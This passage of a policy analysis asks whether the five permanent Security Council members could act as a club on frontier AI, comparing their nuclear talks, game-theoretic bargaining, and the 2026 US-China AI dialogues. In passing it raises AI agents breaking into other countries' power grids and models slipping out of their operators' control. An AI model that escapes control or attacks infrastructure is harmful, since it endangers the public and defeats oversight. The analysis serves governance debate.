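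The legal basis would be much harder to reproduce. The NPT gives the five a special status, but in return it obliges them to pursue disarmament and provides a conference at which other countries can complain. No treaty gives the five any status in AI. India or South Korea could reasonably ask why they were not invited to talks on AI, and nobody would have the right to ask the five for results.

Ownership is a deeper difference. Each of the five governments owns its warheads and employs the people who guard them, so a diplomat who explains its nuclear policy is describing something the government controls. An American diplomat who described a training run at OpenAI would be passing on what the company had chosen to tell the US government, and could not promise to stop the run unless American law gave the government that power. The five could bring company staff into the talks, much as Shah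 wants technologists in the nuclear delegations. The companies would then hear their rivals' governments discuss their products, and some would probably refuse to say much.

The five also had nuclear doctrines to exchange when they met in London in 2009, having spent decades working out what they would do with the weapons. None of them has published anything similar for frontier AI, such as when it would order a training run to stop or how it would respond if another country's AI agents broke into its power grid. Diplomats whose governments have no policy usually have no instructions either, so they can do little except listen, although early talks might let officials influence each other's policies before they harden.

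### Whether the talks protected the five

Critics of the P5 process argue that it has mainly helped the five to resist pressure to disarm. In 2013, after consulting each other, all five stayed away from a conference in Oslo on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons. Their joint statement from Geneva the next month called the "step-by-step process" of disarmament a "proven route", although countries without nuclear weapons were complaining that few steps had been taken.

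The 2026 review conference gave the critics better evidence. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft, even as they quarrelled in public about arsenals and testing. The Arms Control Association's *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* adds that they would not even commit to holding discussions urgently. Only a call for "constructive dialogue" remained. InDepthNews reports that Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group, thought the document read as if the nuclear-armed states had written it.

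Defenders reply that the critics blame the talks for failing at something they were never meant to do. Shah argues for keeping the process because it preserves habits of communication among governments that have lost most of their other restraints. The United States and Russia exchange nuclear warnings through centres that are staffed around the clock and, he writes, have never lost contact. Not every pair among the five has anything similar, and they could at least use the P5 process to map the gaps. Shah also accepts part of the criticism, since he wants the five to answer questions from countries without nuclear weapons and to hold joint events with them.

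Even without the talks, the five would probably have resisted disarmament, because each has its own reasons to keep its weapons. They took similar positions on resolution 80/23 but gave different explanations. The talks do make it easier for them to organise a common front. Defenders of the talks are right that ending them would not bring disarmament closer, but they have not shown that the talks have made nuclear war less likely. So little has been published that perhaps nobody outside the talks could show this.

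Talks on frontier AI could go wrong in the same way. The five might declare that humans must stay in control and then cite the declaration whenever other countries asked for independent tests of their laboratories. Regular questioning by outsiders would make this harder. The failed 2026 draft would have introduced face-to-face discussions of the five's national reports at the next NPT conference. The five could agree to something similar for AI, such as annual reports to the UN's Global Dialogue. Without a treaty, however, they could stop if they disliked the questions.

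## Whether the five could act as a club on AI

A club that prevented an AI catastrophe would require far more of the five permanent members than their nuclear talks do. The case for trying anyway has four premises:

1. An AI catastrophe would endanger all five permanent members.
2. A small group can strike a bargain that 193 states cannot.
3. Each of the five can answer for the AI developers on its own soil.
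4. The Security Council can then extend the bargain to every other state.

The five could protect everyone by agreeing among themselves. They did something similar with resolution 1540, which they negotiated among themselves for months before showing the text to the elected members, and which then bound every state. But that resolution mostly restrained terrorists and smugglers, whereas an agreement on frontier AI would restrain American and Chinese companies.

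### Do the five face a common danger?

*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), a Forbes commentary that the Geneva Centre for Security Policy republished, finds the same four fears in the policies of rival countries: escalating cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and autonomous systems that their operators cannot reliably control. Its evidence includes Chinese safety frameworks, a South Korean law and American bills. It also cites Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, who said in May 2026 that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists.

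A terrorist with an engineered pathogen would threaten all five governments, and none of them would gain from the attack. But the five mostly fear cyberattacks from one another, and they are unlikely to form a club against something that several of them do. In November 2026 Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

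Loss of control over AI would hurt everyone, but only governments that believe in the danger will be motivated by it. ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) contrasts Trump, who has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, with Xi Jinping, who said AI must develop under human control.

The Concert of Europe had a stronger motive to cooperate because its members had just fought Napoleon for years. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in the 1980s that concerts form after such wars and weaken as the memory fades. The break-ins of summer 2026 alarmed officials but did far too little damage to have the same effect. For now, the premise that the five face a common danger holds well for biological weapons but only partly for loss of control.

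### What small groups are good at

Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why small groups often provide things that benefit all their members when large groups fail to. In a large group, each member gets a tiny part of the benefit, and nobody notices if one contributes nothing. In a small group, a member may gain enough to contribute anyway, and the others can see who is shirking. Bargaining is also simpler. A group of *n* countries contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that could disagree, which is 10 for the five permanent members and 18,528 for the whole UN.

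But Olson's reasoning depends on how benefits and costs are divided among countries, and only indirectly on how many countries there are. Suppose a safety measure is worth *V* to the world and costs one country *C*, and that country gets a share *s* of the benefit. The country will adopt the measure even without help if *sV* is greater than *C*. The United States and China have large shares because they have so much to lose, and they also have nearly all the frontier AI to restrain. Olson therefore gives a reason to keep the group small and fill it with the countries that would carry out the measures, but no reason to choose the five permanent members.

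A small group can also fail because its members expect each other to cheat. In the standard model of a repeated bargain, two rivals each get *R* in every round in which both comply, and *P* once both have stopped complying. A country that cheats first gets *T* in that round. Complying is worthwhile if

δ ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*)

where δ is the weight a government gives to the next round compared with the present one. If *T* is 5, *R* is 3 and *P* is 1, then δ must be at least 0.5. If cheating could win a lasting lead worth 20, δ must be at least 0.89. A government that expects the first country with superintelligence to dominate the others will find almost any bargain hard to trust, even with only one partner. Inspections help because they shorten the time in which a cheat can profit, which lowers *T*.

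The best-known recent proposal for a new concert is *The New Concert of Powers* (2021), by the American foreign policy scholars Richard Haass and Charles Kupchan. It suggests a standing group of China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia and the United States, whose members would not need to share political values. They would consult privately and leave binding decisions to existing bodies such as the Security Council, a division of labour close to the one in the argument for a five-power club. But the proposed membership is a problem for that argument, because it includes India and Japan, leaves out Britain, and gives France a voice only through the European Union. Japan also matters more than Britain, France or Russia to the supply of AI chips.

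Even an agreement between two countries can break down over something unrelated to its purpose. Wasil and colleagues note that President Putin gave Western support for Ukraine as the main reason for suspending Russia's participation in the New START nuclear treaty in 2023. Three of the five permanent members support Ukraine, so an AI club of the five would start with the same dispute.

### Answering for companies and binding everyone else

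Each of the five could pass laws to control its developers, but the United States, whose promise would matter most, has chosen not to. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. GCSP notes that the order rejects mandatory licensing. An American negotiator therefore could not promise that OpenAI would comply with an agreement. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents, and New York sets a reporting deadline of about 72 hours, but neither state can conclude a treaty with China.

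China could make a firmer promise about its companies' future models, but it could not recall the ones that people around the world have already downloaded. Britain, France and Russia have much less frontier AI development to make promises about. The premise about developers is therefore false today, though it could become true if Congress acted.

If the five agreed on a bargain, the Council could extend it to other states with the votes of at least four elected members. This is the soundest of the four premises, although Taiwan would remain outside. But the Council could just as well extend a bargain between two countries, and the history of the Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests that two may be enough to start one. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the treaty to disarmament negotiators in Geneva. Most countries had already joined when France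 and China did in 1992.

### Washington and Beijing alone

The United States and China have begun to deal directly with each other on AI. Their presidents met three times in 2026 and reached more of their agreements on AI orally than in writing.

| Meeting | In writing | Only said |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | No signed agreement | Both governments would hold a dialogue on AI; Bessent expected a protocol on terrorists |
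| Washington, September | Separate but matching statements on a dialogue and an incident channel | Bessent had spoken of incidents that affect national security |
| Shenzhen, November | China's account of Xi's remarks on safety and human control | Trump: "joint guardrails"; Bessent: humans involved in military decisions |

The May talks ended with nothing signed (Stan, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, 2026). But a few days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the presidents had agreed on talks between their governments (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The first dialogue took place in September, just before Xi's state visit and while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). Economic officials meeting in New York discussed how to share information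 on AI risks and give early warning of threats (Hürriyet Daily News, *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*).

The September statements by the United States and China are the firmest result so far. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both, and they match almost word for word. The two countries established a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round due in November, and agreed to set up a channel for incidents. The American text uses the term "super intelligence" where the Chinese text uses "AI", although the White House said that both sides had agreed to the new name. More seriously, Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) points out that neither government has explained which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each would tell the other.

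The Shenzhen meeting of 19 November produced bigger claims but less text. Trump said the two countries needed some "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). He also warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). On the Chinese side, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi's view that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. It does not mention guardrails, an agreement on military decisions, the incident channel or the dialogue, even though its next round was due that month.

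The account of the agreement on military decisions comes from Bessent, who described it on television the next day. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". The second rule is much narrower. A warship's defensive gun that fires automatically at an incoming missile breaks the first rule but probably not the second. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

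Despite these gaps, the US-China route has gone further than anything the five have tried. It involves the only two governments whose consent is essential, and their presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 in Miami. In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the emphasis on working-level contacts as an attempt to make stability less dependent on the two leaders.

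The dialogue between Washington and Beijing is also fragile. Washington tightened its limits on Chinese access to AI chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. In February 2023, just after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A crisis line therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone will answer. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) says that the two governments need "a habit of talking", and a few months of summits have barely begun to build one.

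### What three more members would add or cost

Including Britain, France and Russia could make the talks more durable. In July 2024 China suspended its nuclear arms talks with the United States over American arms sales to Taiwan, but it stayed in the five-country talks and took over as their coordinator that year. If a similar dispute halted the two countries' AI dialogue, their officials could still meet in a group of five without either side appearing to give in. Warnings would also reach Britain and France, which could pass them to allies. Any of the three could veto a resolution based on the bargain, so they would have to be consulted eventually.

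Including all five would cause problems before it brought any benefits. The group would have ten bilateral relationships to manage, rather than the one difficult relationship between the United States and China. China might expect the United States, Britain and France to arrive with a common position, and Russia could make its consent depend on concessions over Ukraine, which have little to do with AI. American officials would probably share less about a laboratory accident if Russian intelligence were likely to read it the same day.

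The Center on International Cooperation saw AI governance moving at three scales in September 2026: coalitions of like-minded states, the US–China deal on incidents, and the UN's universal processes. A club of the five is not among them, but it would be most useful between the last two. Washington and Beijing would settle the substance, then use the group to find out what Russia, Britain and France could accept before anyone took a text to the Council. This role would be worth having, though it is much smaller than the one described in the argument for a club.

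### The states left out

Governments left out of such a bargain could object whether two countries made it or five, because they would live with the results of frontier AI without having had a say in the rules. The Center on International Cooperation reports that AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at the General Assembly's high-level week in September 2026, compared with five speeches four years earlier. The five permanent members also have their own interests, and might use a club on AI to justify their lead as a safety measure, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty let them keep their nuclear weapons.

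The Stimson Center says developing countries fear being left behind. It warns that rules written mainly in rich countries may not meet the needs of others, and that power will become more unequal if advanced AI stays in a few wealthy countries. GCSP notes that India and many other countries judge AI governance largely by who gets access to the best models, and on what conditions.

The obvious reply is that any deal that binds the leading developers helps the states left out. If American law forced OpenAI to contain its agents, Australia's health statistics would be safer without Australia giving anything up. Sierra Leone cannot inspect a laboratory in California, and rejecting an agreement between countries that can would not give it that power. On this view, a good rule made by an unrepresentative group is better than no rule.

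The reply works for duties that fall only on the developers, such as containment during tests. It is weaker when a deal also restricts other countries. A rule that stopped dangerous models from spreading might stop useful ones too, and a limit on training might bar Indian companies from reaching a level that American companies had already passed. Outsiders would also have to trust the club's assurance that its members complied. An agreement to prevent extinction could also leave a few companies with enormous power, which the members might not see as a problem.

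The five also could not enforce any serious agreement alone. The Netherlands, South Korea, Malaysia and the Gulf states would have to enforce parts of it, and officials enforce a rule more willingly if their government helped write it.

The International Atomic Energy Agency offers a compromise, because its board guarantees seats to capable states but gives no state a veto. According to Wasil and colleagues, 13 of the 35 seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and all the agency's members elect the other 22 for two-year terms. The agency also helps its members use nuclear energy peacefully, which gives countries without nuclear weapons a reason to join. A similar AI body would reserve seats for the United States, China and the main chip suppliers, and could offer everyone else testing tools and defensive software. Britain might qualify for a reserved seat through its testing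 institute, but Russia probably would not.

### Four things the five could try

A joint statement on human control would be the easiest step for the five to agree on. Xi and Bessent have already supplied most of the wording, and Britain and France would sign almost any version. Russia is the most likely to object, because it has resisted even a promise limited to nuclear launch. The armed forces of all five would object to Bessent's broader wording, since it would cover defensive weapons they already use. The United States might accept a statement by the five but still oppose Council endorsement of it as a step towards global governance. If the statement also promised that developers could always shut down their models, Google and Meta might complain, as neither signed the Paris Call. A statement limited to "major military actions" has a fair chance, but it would not cover civilian laboratories,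 where the accidents of 2026 happened.

Notifying each other of serious incidents would do more good. The five could extend the US–China channel to include all of them and agree on a definition of a serious incident. GCSP suggests a definition that includes the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), harmful autonomous cyberattacks, failed biological safeguards and significant loss of control. It also suggests a reporting deadline of about 72 hours.

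The convention on early notification of nuclear accidents is an encouraging precedent. Governments adopted it in September 1986, five months after the explosion at Chernobyl, and all five permanent members belong to it. But radiation from Chernobyl revealed the accident by setting off alarms at a Swedish power station. The victim of a break-in by an AI agent may not know which country the agent came from, so a similar system for AI would rely more on governments to report honestly.

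AI companies would object to incident reports that exposed trade secrets or invited lawsuits. Intelligence agencies would object to revealing software flaws they might want to use themselves, and no government would report its own cyberattack to the target. China has never disclosed a serious accident at one of its AI laboratories to the Council, and it might hesitate to start doing so in front of Russia and three Western powers. The United States would refuse to report to a UN committee. A confidential exchange limited to accidents is still realistic, particularly if it starts between the United States and China.

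A ban on AI-made biological weapons would be easier to promise than either, because all five already belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, but it would be hard to verify. The convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme for years after joining it. Wasil and colleagues record that the United States rejected a proposed verification method because it might expose proprietary information. American AI and drug companies could raise the same objection today.

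Russia and China would probably distrust any inspection scheme run by Western experts, and the distrust is mutual. In November 2022 Russia asked the Council to investigate alleged American biological weapons work in Ukraine. Only China voted with it, the three Western permanent members voted against, and all ten elected members abstained. Companies that publish their models, including several Chinese developers, would object too, since users can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model. The five could probably agree on, at most, a ban aimed at terrorists, with each government testing its own country's models for dangerous biological knowledge.

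Verified limits on training are the hardest of the four, and the only one that would directly slow the race. In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) judges a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely and sees more room for cooperation on particular dangers. Governments have come closer to agreeing on which models deserve attention. GCSP describes a reference band of roughly 10^26 to 10^27 calculations that draws on South Korean, Chinese and American drafts. The band would mark models for closer scrutiny but would not forbid anyone to train them.

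The United States would object because a limit would restrain its companies first. China would object to foreign inspectors, and might also refuse a limit that kept it permanently in second place unless the United States lifted its chip controls. Developers in both countries would lobby against the limit. The Gulf states would worry about their investments in data centres, and India would worry about never catching up.

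Verification would have to be stricter than it was for missiles. Under the first START treaty, American and Russian inspectors could watch certain factories around the clock and check every vehicle large enough to carry a missile. When Russia ended inspections under New START, both countries said they would keep to the numerical limits, and satellite images could still show silos and submarines. Satellite images can also show a data centre, but not whether its chips are being used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions. If inspectors left, each side would soon have to assume the other was cheating. Britain, France and Russia could do little about that, because almost all the chips would be American or Chinese.
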